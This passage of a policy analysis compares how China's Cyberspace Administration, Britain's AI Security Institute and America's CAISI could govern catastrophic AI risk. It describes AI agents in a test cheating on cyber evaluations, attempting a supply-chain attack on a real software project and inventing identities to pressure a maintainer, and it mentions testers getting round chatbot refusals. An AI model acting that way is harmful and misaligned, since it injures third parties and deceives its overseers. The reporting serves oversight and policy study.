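Zhang and colleagues think regulators could act before the law is in place by making frontier safety policies and dangerous-capability evaluations a condition of the filing. Each policy would include an emergency plan. Regulators could either let each company choose its own thresholds or set the safeguards themselves.

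They fit these duties into the four phases that the Emergency Response Law prescribes for floods, industrial accidents and epidemics. They focus mostly on the first two, and compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than fire escapes, which limit the losses. The table lists their main measures and the lowest level of rule that would probably be enough for each.

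| Phase | Measure | Rule needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Frontier safety policy for public services | Revised standard |
| | Common tests for dangerous capabilities | New standard |
| | Companies share information about threats | Voluntary agreement |
| | Direct line between developers and authorities | Guidance, or a CAC measure to make its use compulsory |
| Monitoring and early warning | Dangerous-capability evaluations at filing | Revised standard |
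| | Monitoring for suspicious requests | Revised standard |
| | Computing providers watch for AI copying itself | New measure, probably with the industry ministry |
| Response and rescue | Suspend public access to a dangerous model | Existing powers over public services |
| | Suspend the developer's internal access | Statute or State Council regulation |
| | Report dangerous findings as well as incidents | New CAC measure |
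| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate failures without assigning blame | Guidance, or a statute to protect those who report |
| | Update policies and rehearse emergencies | Revised guidelines |

### What a standard can do

The core of the proposal, the policy and the tests, requires the least legal change, because TC260 could add both by revising GB/T 45654-2025. TC260 took about 14 months to move from its requirements of February 2024 to the national standard of April 2025. Guidance can be quicker, as the emergency guidelines took nine months from draft to publication.

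A standard would apply only where the filing requirement does, so it would still miss internal models, some business products and foreign launches. The CAC would also need to watch for changes to a policy after approving it. When Anthropic revised its own policy in February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues cite this as a reason for binding rules, but a rule that only required a company to have a policy would not stop it from rewriting the policy when a threshold became inconvenient.

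### What needs a measure or a statute

A new CAC measure could extend testing to business products and foreign launches and require companies to report dangerous findings before anyone is harmed. The seven authorities that issued the Interim Measures would probably have to agree to any change to them. Under China's Legislation Law, a ministry cannot add to companies' duties without a basis in a statute or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law could help provide that basis because it commits the state to strengthening AI risk monitoring and assessment, but it is a weak basis for controlling research inside a company.

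Formal licensing is harder because the Administrative Licensing Law does not allow ministries to create licences by themselves. The CAC has avoided this problem for public chatbots by calling its requirement a filing, though in practice it is a licence. Officials could hardly call an order to stop training a model, or to cut off its developer's own staff from using it, a filing.

Serious penalties also need a legal basis that ranks above a ministry's own measures. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, those measures can introduce only warnings, public criticism and capped fines. A company that had spent heavily on a frontier model could treat a capped fine as a cost of launching it. The State Council could authorise stronger penalties, and probably a licensing requirement, by issuing a regulation. This would be faster than passing a law, but it would still require a decision by a body well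 above the CAC.

The CAC and TC260 could introduce tests at launch largely on their own, but control over the earlier and potentially more dangerous stages depends on people above them.

### Reasons to doubt an easy extension

Zhang Linghan says the present rules rely on researchers' ethics and timely reporting and do not require regular red-teaming. Her account carries particular weight because she led the drafting of one of the AI laws proposed by scholars. Reporting can work only if someone has run the test that would reveal a danger, a researcher recognises it, and the employer is willing to disclose it even when that might delay a launch.

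She and other legal scholars wrote about future rules in the journal *Science*, with co-authors from Alibaba and DeepSeek. AI Safety in China reports that they describe the exemptions for research and open-source release as good for innovation, but recommend "a more cautious approach" to frontier models. These exemptions account for much of what the filing does not cover. If the scholars who advise on an AI law want to keep them, the law might leave the largest gaps open, unless the cautious approach means that the most capable models are not exempt.

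Voluntary promises have not filled the gaps either. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, pledged to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. A revised version in July 2025 added risks from misuse "in frontier fields". Three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, had also promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. All three were among the eight signatories, out of 20 worldwide, that had not published one when Zhang and colleagues wrote. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments but do not require them.

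The history of the filing standard is the most direct evidence against the proposal. In February 2024, TC260 warned about weapons and self-replication, and Zhang and colleagues treat that warning as a precedent for testing. But TC260 dropped it from the national standard only seven months after describing similar dangers in its own framework.

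## What the Cyberspace Administration's past expansions and incentives suggest

The CAC started out policing websites and now also regulates cybersecurity, personal data, algorithms and chatbots. Its record in those fields is probably the best evidence of how it would handle catastrophic risk, although none of them required its staff to judge anything as technical as a biology test of an AI model.

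### From websites to algorithms

The agency began in May 2011 as the State Internet Information Office, part of a government information office that was the public face of the Party's external propaganda office. Its first job was to clean up the internet and manage online news and propaganda, according to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022). In August 2014 the State Council put a reorganised version of the office in charge of online content, and the office took its present English name.

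The new mandate did not immediately give the CAC much influence. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that the young agency struggled to rein in better-resourced ones, including the Propaganda Department and the police ministry. In an early assessment, the German think tank MERICS found that the CAC had not yet managed to expand much beyond censorship and digital propaganda.

The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 then widened the CAC's role by letting it coordinate cybersecurity work, including security reviews and controls on data leaving the country. Two laws passed in 2021 extended that role to data security and personal information. Between 2016 and 2021, the Party also turned the committee above the CAC into a central commission chaired by Xi Jinping, and listed the CAC among the bodies directly under the Central Committee. The agency therefore uses state powers without formally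 belonging to the State Council.

By 2022 the CAC dominated technology regulation, according to the Carnegie Endowment's history of Chinese AI policy. It had begun regulating algorithms with little technical preparation. Sheehan reports that when officials first met companies about their algorithm filings, they seemed to understand so little of the detail that company representatives resorted to metaphors. To write the rules, the CAC often borrowed scholars from think tanks linked to the industry and science ministries. Its officials then learned on the job which information was useful and which interventions were feasible.

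This history helps the case for redirection, because the CAC expanded into areas its staff knew little about, and they did learn. But they could learn by trial and error because, if a rule on news feeds turned out badly, they could write another one the next year.

### The Didi review

At the end of June 2021, the ride-hailing company Didi raised $4.4 billion by selling shares in New York. Two days later the CAC opened its first cybersecurity review and stopped the company from registering new users. Didi had reportedly gone ahead with the sale after the regulator asked it to wait. The review rules at the time covered purchases of network products and services that might endanger security, and Didi's share sale did not appear to involve such a purchase.

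The CAC proposed the missing power eight days after it opened the review. The *Cybersecurity Review Measures (Revised)*, translated by Creemers and Webster (2022), require services with more than one million users to pass a review before they list abroad. The rules took effect in February 2022, about seven months after the draft. The CAC issued the draft alone, but the final text records the consent of 12 other bodies, including the industry, police and state-security ministries.

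It is less clear who supplied the technical expertise. In its account of the case, translated by Webster (2022) in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses*, the CAC says it questioned people, collected technical evidence and ordered Didi to hand over material. It found 16 violations, including the illegal collection of nearly 12 million screenshots from users' phones. DigiChina could not establish how the CAC's review office worked with other agencies. The precise counts suggest that whoever did the work had much deeper access to Didi's systems than an official gets from a chatbot test account.

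The CAC's review of Didi lasted more than a year, although the rules allowed 45 days in ordinary cases and up to three and a half months in contested ones. In July 2022 the CAC fined the company 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), and its chief executive and president one million yuan each. Brussee, in *Didi fine marks new phase in Beijing’s rectification of tech sector*, puts the company's fine at more than 4 percent of its annual revenue. The case is the best precedent for the CAC punishing a leading Chinese company severely enough to deter others.

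The DiDi decision by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is a poor precedent for careful regulation. The lawyer Mingli Shi points out in *Unpacking the DiDi Decision* (DigiChina, 2022) that a cybersecurity case ended in a penalty based mainly on privacy violations, and that nobody explained the change. The privacy law allowed a much larger fine than the two security laws. It also assigned enforcement to State Council departments, yet the CAC alone signed the decision. Shi adds that the CAC applied laws retroactively.

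The CAC withheld its national-security findings and never published the full decision, so other companies could not tell which of Didi's actions had led to which response.

### The queue for data exports

The CAC's second big expansion involved much more routine work. From September 1, 2022, companies needed its approval to send "important data" (data of national significance) or large amounts of personal information abroad. Much of the expertise came from inside the agency. It had created a data bureau in 2021 under Hu Xiao, who had already led the design of the export rules as a deputy chief of its cybersecurity bureau, according to Geopolitechs' *China's head of top data security regulator*. Provincial offices checked applications first, and the CAC consulted the commerce ministry, the planning commission and the regulator of the company's industry.

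The first approval took more than four months. It went to a Beijing hospital working on a cancer study with researchers in Amsterdam, according to Caixin Global's *Cancer Collaboration Becomes First Overseas Data Transfer Approved Under New Regime* (2023). By mid-August 2023, companies had filed an estimated 3,000 applications with provincial offices, and only 40 to 50 companies had received a final pass, according to lawyers interviewed for PaRR's *China’s stringent data export assessments leave MNCs in limbo, say lawyers*. Some companies withdrew and refiled four or five times before the central office would look at their applications.

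The reviewers mostly did legal work. They asked whether people had given separate consent for their data to go abroad and whether the company needed to send it, which an official can usually determine from documents. Even so, at one point the CAC had approved only about a quarter of all applications and thousands were still waiting, according to China Economic Review's *China yet to approve around 75% of data export applications*. By then the CAC had stopped publishing approval figures. Businesses complained about the cost, and 41 percent of the companies in the European Chamber's *European Businesses Call for More Clarity in China's Data Regulations* reported pressure to keep their data or operations in China.

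The CAC responded by loosening its review rules. Gong's *A Game Changer?* dates the proposal to September 28, 2023, and the CAC adopted it on March 22, 2024. The new rules exempted some kinds of transfer from review, extended approvals from two years to three, and let free-trade zones write their own lists of data that still needed checking.

The central office had completed 234 assessments by May 8, 2024, or about 12 a month since the system began. By March 2025 the total was 298, according to Global Times' *Cyber agency clarifies outbound data transfer regulation* (2025), so the pace after the relaxation fell to about six a month. MLex's *China unveils important data security review pass rates in policy update* (2025) counts 13 since the end of 2024. The CAC seems to have relieved the pressure mainly by requiring fewer reviews, and there is no sign in the figures that its reviewers got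 faster.

The official refusal rate is low, but like the list of filed AI models, it misses most of the filtering. Hu reported 26 refusals among the 234 completed assessments, about 11 percent. Chik's *China approved more than 90 per cent of overseas data transfers* reports a similar figure from the CAC, which said it had approved more than 90 percent of data exports in 2024. But only 262 applications had reached the central office by May 2024, compared with the estimated 3,000 filed in the provinces nine months earlier. The rest had presumably stalled, or the applicants had given up or no longer needed approval.

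The CAC kept checking the most sensitive cases, which is encouraging for catastrophic risk. By March 2025 it had refused seven of 44 projects involving important data, or 16 percent. A system for frontier models could likewise exempt thousands of ordinary apps and concentrate on a few developers, so the backlog in the large-model filing does not necessarily rule it out. The type of work is a bigger problem. The CAC took months to begin approving exports when it mostly had to read consent forms, and reading the raw results of a virology test would be much harder.

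### What CAC officials have reason to care about

Zhuang Rongwen has led the CAC since 2018. He also runs the office of the Party commission above it and serves as a deputy head of the Propaganda Department. In 2022, the CAC's website listed his propaganda post first, according to DigiChina.

Officials at the Cyberspace Administration answer mainly to the Party. The only remedies DigiChina found on the agency's website were a director's mailbox and a channel for reporting breaches of Party discipline. An official who approves a chatbot that then insults the leadership has made a mistake that anyone can capture in a screenshot. If the same official never asks whether the chatbot can help someone grow a virus, superiors may not notice for years, and probably never will unless something goes wrong.

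The political pressure may have eased a little. A Carnegie Endowment history suggests that officials worry less about chatbots than about social media, because a chatbot's slip about Taiwan reaches one user while a viral post reaches millions. That could leave officials more time for other dangers. But the same history describes specialised CAC teams auditing models with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions.

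Economic growth is also a reason to avoid delay. In April 2023 the CAC proposed requiring generative AI providers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, which was practically impossible. Scholars objected in public, Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final rules in July were softer. The planning commission, which signed those rules second, after the CAC, has since promoted checks on whether new regulations would harm the economy or business confidence.

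A frontier test would be easier to comply with than that first draft, since a company can run a biology evaluation but cannot guarantee that everything on the internet is true. The test might still delay an important model at a bad time. The Carnegie Endowment finds that China's leaders have tended to tighten control when they felt technologically strong and to loosen it when they felt behind or the economy was weak. After DeepSeek's breakthrough in 2025, they had a strong AI industry and a weak economy, so the pattern does not clearly predict what they will do.

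### How "AI safety" could become more content control

The easiest way for the CAC to take on catastrophic risk would be to treat dangerous knowledge as another kind of forbidden content. It could add questions about weapons to the existing question banks, tell companies to make their models refuse to answer them, and count the refusals. Companies already have the staff and procedures for this. Officials could truthfully report that they had acted, although the number of refusals is a poor measure of what a model can do.

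The Didi case makes this outcome more plausible. The CAC opened a national security review, then publicly justified the punishment largely with a count of screenshots, face scans and location records. It may have kept serious security findings secret. But it built its public case around countable violations that carried a large fine, and refusals are much easier to count than dangerous capabilities.

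Companies might also put their effort into the tests they already face. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Sheehan says Chinese developers' testing for frontier risks is nowhere near the level of American developers', and links this to their heavy compliance burden. More questions in the same format would add to that burden and might leave even less time for frontier-risk testing.

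Senior officials already discuss political and technical dangers together, as the state security minister, Chen Yixin, did in a September 2026 essay that ranked political security first. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) describes his warning that hostile forces were using generative AI and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply. Chen also warned that AI makes it easier to find software vulnerabilities and attack critical infrastructure. The article mentions neither biological weapons nor loss of control.

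Chen proposed the same remedies for every risk on his list, including rumours and attacks on power grids, though he did not claim these were equally dangerous. He called for better coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, new laws, and a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning. Rumours are far more common than attacks on power grids, so the platform's staff could easily spend most of their time on rumours. Beijing also dismissed American calls to slow AI development (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

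China watchers disagree about why biological weapons get less attention. Sheehan tentatively suggests that Americans expect attacks by foreign terrorists, while Chinese leaders mostly fear other states, above all the United States. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official responsible for China, rejects this. He says Xi's government plans for worst cases more than any other he can think of, and is relatively unconcerned because of its assumptions about how much AI adds to existing dangers. If he is right, a convincing test result might change officials' minds fairly quickly.

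### Rivals with a claim to frontier risk

Several other bodies could reasonably ask for the job.

| Body | Its claim | What weakens the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Technical standards and CAICT's model tests | It also promotes the industry |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning, computing infrastructure and growing influence over AI policy | Little expertise in model safety |
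| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research policy and AI ethics | It did not sign the rules on recommendation algorithms or synthetic media |
| Ministry of Public Security | Cybercrime, network security and police powers | It deals mostly with systems already in use |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence on foreign cyber threats | It might want to use a dangerous capability itself |

The agencies' work already overlaps. In March 2026 the industry ministry published "six dos and six don'ts" for OpenClaw users, and a national emergency centre issued its own warning about the product (ChinaAET, 2026). Duplicate advice does little harm, but different thresholds for stopping a launch would be a bigger problem, especially if a company could appeal to the more lenient agency.

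Asia Society considers this fragmentation deliberate. Xi has divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders, whose agencies check one another. He might therefore be reluctant to give the CAC sole control over frontier AI risk, even if it asked.

The CAC usually drafts a rule, borrows experts from rival agencies and then invites those agencies to sign, which gives them a stake in enforcing it. This could work for cyber risks, since the police, state-security and industry ministries all have relevant staff. For biological risks, the CAC would also need health and biosafety authorities, none of which were among the 12 bodies that approved its revised review rules.

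### The case for the CAC

The CAC's strongest advantage over its rivals is its access to China's top leaders. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, also sits on the commission that oversees the agency. Asia Society expects AI warnings sent through the CAC to reach the leadership quickly. If the CAC had someone who could recognise a frightening test result, the result might therefore lead to a decision within days.

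The agency also writes rules fast. It published draft rules on generative AI about five months after ChatGPT appeared, and the final version three months later. It is still expanding. In June 2026, with the consent of the industry and police ministries, it adopted new rules on assessing data-security risks, according to Sinocism's *Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment* (2026). But with data exports, the CAC wrote rules long before it could apply them smoothly.

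Sheehan sees a broader pattern that favours redirection. With the internet, Chinese leaders first controlled political speech, then used the technology to upgrade the economy, and only then dealt with its wider effects on society. He thinks AI is just entering the third stage. That stage's first major rule, issued in April 2026, covers human-like chatbots and deals with issues such as addiction and the protection of minors. Gewirtz similarly expects a wider crackdown on AI companies, like the one that hit internet companies after years in which officials mainly demanded censorship. The pattern makes more regulation likely, but officials could turn next to either weapons or unemployment.

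In July 2026 Xi called for AI to stay under human control. Such a statement makes it politically safer for officials to raise the subject, and a specific order from him could overcome resistance from any ministry. But Xi had already said in 2018 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. Sheehan explains that Xi set the direction and left the details to others, and the CAC's first rules after that speech dealt with news feeds and deepfakes. The 2026 statement would be stronger evidence of redirection if an order to test for loss of control followed.

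### What wider powers could do to speech and openness

The CAC is China's main internet censor, so it could also use any new AI safety powers for censorship. Software that flags users who ask about toxins could also flag those who ask about a protest. Access to unfiltered models would help officials look for dangerous knowledge, but it would also let them find political knowledge they wanted developers to remove more thoroughly.

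The CAC could also use safety as a pretext. DigiChina suspects that politics drove the Didi review more than data security did. A developer that ignored an informal request from the CAC could face a safety review of its next model, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the danger was real.

Companies would have little protection against this. DigiChina found that the CAC published no account of its internal structure, no budget and no annual report on open government. Under its data export rules, a company that is turned down can ask only the CAC to reconsider, and the CAC's second decision is final. In 2019 a Harbin court held that the local cyberspace office was not an administrative body that people could sue, although the Shanghai office seems to have accepted its status as a defendant the following year.

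Some secrecy is necessary, because a detailed report on how a model helped design a pathogen could help the next attacker. But the CAC already keeps quiet about models that fail the filing, and it might do the same with a dangerous one. Chinese officials have begun to treat AI expertise as a state secret. The Carnegie Endowment reported that some DeepSeek employees had surrendered their passports because of the information they could access. Researchers under such restrictions would find it hard to warn colleagues abroad.

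Chinese regulators can be more open than this. When the State Administration for Market Regulation fined Alibaba for monopolistic practices, it published a detailed decision, as the legal scholar Jamie Horsley points out in DigiChina's forum on Didi. The CAC could likewise publish its thresholds for frontier models, the number of models it tested and the number it held back, while keeping the test questions secret. Listing catastrophic risks separately in law, with dedicated testers and a right of appeal, would also make it harder to punish political speech in the name of safety. These changes would require the CAC to accept limits on its discretion that it has avoided in most of its other work.

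## What the British and American institutes can test but cannot compel

AISI and CAISI have much of the expertise that the CAC lacks, but neither has any power over a model's launch. No statute sets out their duties. Governments created them inside existing departments and can move, rename or shrink them without legislation. They can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

### Money, staff and names

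AISI is part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to its government web page, *AI Security Institute*, and was previously part of the science department. AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of computing. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led a team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI.

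*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star, describes how four of the institute's experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. AISI also studies how tests can mislead. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. In October it tested whether developers can make open-weight protein models safer by filtering their training data, much as TC260 recommends for other models. The filtering worked, but further training might undo it.

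CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Its job, according to its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It must also look for back doors in foreign models and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That last task gives CAISI a stake in the success of the companies it tests, which would be awkward if it became a regulator.

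Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. The British government said that AISI would concentrate on crime and national security, although the institute still studies loss of control and how chatbots influence people. MeriTalk reported that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". Lutnick signalled more clearly than the British government that his department's institute would not restrain the industry.

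CAISI's second name change, to CAISSI in autumn 2026, is less informative about its work. It follows President Trump's campaign to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter who said "AI" at a briefing on a nationwide halt to flights.

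### What the companies have agreed to

CAISI's predecessor signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may supply models with some or all of their safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

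AISI has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft and works voluntarily with Anthropic and OpenAI. As a trusted partner, it can switch off some of the filters developers put around their models. Both institutes can therefore test much closer to a model's full ability than a Chinese official with a test account can, though the official can keep the model offline.

### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

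An accident led to a recent AISI evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test in July 2026 that compared two simulated networks. The institute ran seven models on them in 122 total runs. It switched off the developers' cyber filters and gave the models open internet access so they could download tools.

In ten of the runs, the models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. One agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust. The agent researched the project's maintainers and invented identities to pressure one of them to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. On July 28, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped the tests within an hour. It has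 found no resulting harm.

Nine of the ten runs were among 43 with Mythos 5, and the tenth was among 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts do not establish how often Mythos 5 misbehaves. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts and files that another had left online. In some runs, a badly written prompt had also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules.

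AISI then tested models for similar behaviour in simulation. One was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3 after voluntarily letting AISI examine it. On September 28, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in these simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

OpenAI's own *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is hard to reconcile with this result, because it describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Both results could be true, since a model may behave better in ordinary coding and worse in a situation that gives it an incentive to attack something. A customer who read only the company's results would not have learned about the second possibility.

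It is also unclear what OpenAI changed because of AISI. Before the launch, the company isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies and required the model to pass an alignment test before staff could use it widely. It also extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to customers' use of the model with tools. But OpenAI attributes these measures to its own safety framework and to an earlier incident involving Hugging Face. AISI's finding does not appear in the system card's change log for September.

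If OpenAI had refused access, AISI could have waited for the launch and tested Astra as a customer, with the safeguards on. It could also have warned ministers or the public, but it could not have forced OpenAI to hand over the model or delay the launch. OpenAI itself set the threshold for "Critical" cyber capability, judged that Astra had reached it and decided that the safeguards were good enough for release.

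### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI needed no agreement to test GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. CAISI finished 22 days later. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then about six months old. It was closer to the frontier in cyber tasks, at about the level of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. Its results on safeguards and security were mixed.

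Testing a model is harder before its weights are released. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) first appeared on July 23, four days before Moonshot released the weights. The institutes ran only selected cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. AISI planned a broader comparison with closed models once the weights were public, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

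The assessment of GLM-5.2 did not require Z.ai's consent, but Z.ai could have done little with the results, because a later fix would not reach copies people had already downloaded. There is no sign that the assessment influenced the company's decision to delay releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3.

The assessment was therefore most useful to people who had to defend against the model. They learned that anyone with enough computing power could now use cyber capabilities that the best closed models had about four months earlier.

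### CAISI's disruptions in 2026

In April 2026 CAISI's new director lost his job within days of starting. His successor, Chris Fall, signed the May agreements and resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has since also served as acting director.

The centre also reportedly paused publishing its evaluations in June, and by August members of Congress were asking why. ABC News overstates this when it says the centre has stopped publishing its research. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes several assessments of Chinese models after June, as well as guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. In late November the centre published NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things.

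Since June, the list has included no report devoted to a new American model. American models appear mainly for comparison with Chinese ones. In late 2024, by contrast, the British and American institutes jointly published pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI now publishes its findings on models it could have downloaded anyway, but not on those it can access only through its agreements with American companies.

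Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think the arrangement could bring CAISI more attention and money. The CAC's closeness to China's leaders presents the same trade-off, because they hear its warnings quickly but can also bury them. A statute could at least fix the CAISI director's term and require the centre to publish a minimum amount about each test.

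AISI has been more stable, but it has no stronger basis in law. A British government that lost interest in frontier risk could cut AISI's budget or give it other work without new legislation. Its 100 specialists could easily find jobs at the companies they test, and a later government could not quickly replace them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work more closely with them. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. It compared the six to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

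OpenAI announced its own arrangement in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The arrangement covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR seems to have the stronger position at Anthropic, at least on paper, because its access is broader. In both cases the evaluators decide what to conclude, and the company has the final say on what is confidential. The reliability of the published reports depends heavily on how narrowly the companies use that right. Readers would lose little if a company removed a supplier's name, but removing the result of a sabotage test could make the whole report misleading.

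These evaluators may see models that the developer uses only internally, which neither China's filing system nor an ordinary pre-launch test would cover. But Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and could decline to renew their access, whereas a bank examiner has a legal right to be there and the bank cannot end the arrangement after a bad report. There are also few such evaluators. METR works inside both companies, and AISI plans to have it review the July incident. If METR overlooked a problem, few other organisations could notice it.

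### The case for voluntary access

Supporters of the voluntary approach can point to how much the companies share. AISI has tested models without their cyber filters and learned how companies develop them. A company might share much less if it could lose its licence over any finding. Its lawyers would check each answer, and its engineers would have good reason to supply only what the law required.

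The CAC's experience offers some support for this, since the regulator can block a launch but seems to get only test accounts and paperwork. But this is weak evidence about how compulsion affects candour, because the CAC apparently never asked for more.

Voluntary testing can also be fast. SC Media reports that AISI found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 within a few hours and had extended it to more complicated attacks after about two days. A licensing body would have to set procedures, hear objections and defend its decisions in court. China's first approval of a data export took more than four months, about as long as it now takes a model to become outdated.

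AISI describes itself as "a startup in the government" and recruits from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of these recruits might leave if their work turned into checking forms. Others might prefer a job in which their findings had consequences, so it is hard to know whether a licensing body would lose more specialists than it attracted.

The UK government also claims in a factsheet that AISI's findings strengthen safeguards and help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". This is plausible, since a company would generally rather fix a weakness that AISI found than see it exploited in an attack. But outsiders can rarely check the claim, because companies seldom say which changes they made in response to an institute's tests.

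### Late, partial and refused access

The strongest evidence against relying on companies' consent is from September 1, 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for selected partners without letting AISI test it first. It had given access to similar American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

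*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported Anthropic's refusal on September 9. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. On September 25, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that neither company was expected to give AISI its next models. This was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. OpenAI, which the government had cited as an example of good cooperation earlier in September, was now reportedly pulling back too.

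ITPro could not get an explanation from Anthropic. The United States had temporarily restricted foreign access to two of the company's models in June, which may have made Anthropic wary of giving a foreign government early access to another. If so, AISI's access depends on the US government as well as on the developers.

The refusal became public within weeks of AISI's report that Mythos 5 had tried to deceive real people, though nothing shows that one led to the other. Still, an institute that needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. AISI published its criticism anyway, including an unfavourable finding on Astra three days after Kelly's article.

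Access that depends on a company's consent can also come too late or be too limited. AISI tested the final launch version of Fable 5. That is the right version for judging the safeguards customers will encounter, but if testers find a serious weakness at that stage, the developer has little time to retrain the model. Under CAISI's agreements, companies may remove a model's safeguards for testing, but they do not have to. A company could truthfully announce that the government had tested its model even if the testers had only a few days with a version that still had its safeguards on.

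The US government also relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily. In September Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

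The refusals weaken the argument that compulsion would make companies less candid with the institutes. AISI has no power to punish anyone, but it lost access anyway. The institutes do benefit from cooperation, but a company can withdraw it when a model is unusually dangerous or commercially important, which is when testing matters most.

A government could make access compulsory without turning the tester into a licensing body. Companies would have to supply each frontier model, with and without safeguards, a set number of weeks before launch, and someone other than the tester would decide how to respond to the results. Engineers could still talk to the testers informally, and AISI could keep its staff and working methods. Some companies would probably share less than they do now, but they could no longer exclude the institute altogether.

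## Where Western governments could find legal power

Neither AISI nor CAISI can require AI developers to provide a model, but several other Western authorities have legal powers over developers. The table lists the main powers, along with a 2026 US executive order that creates none.

| Route | Who acts | What they can demand | When | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | National Security Agency (NSA) | Nothing; developers may offer access | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | None |
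| US export controls | Commerce Department | A licence before foreigners get controlled technology | At any time | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for wilful violations, and civil fines |
| EU AI Act | European Commission's AI Office | Information, access for testing, safety measures, withdrawal | Once the model is on the EU market | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
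| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | A published safety policy, risk summaries and incident reports | Since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general and a new office | Much the same | From January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

### An order that compels nobody

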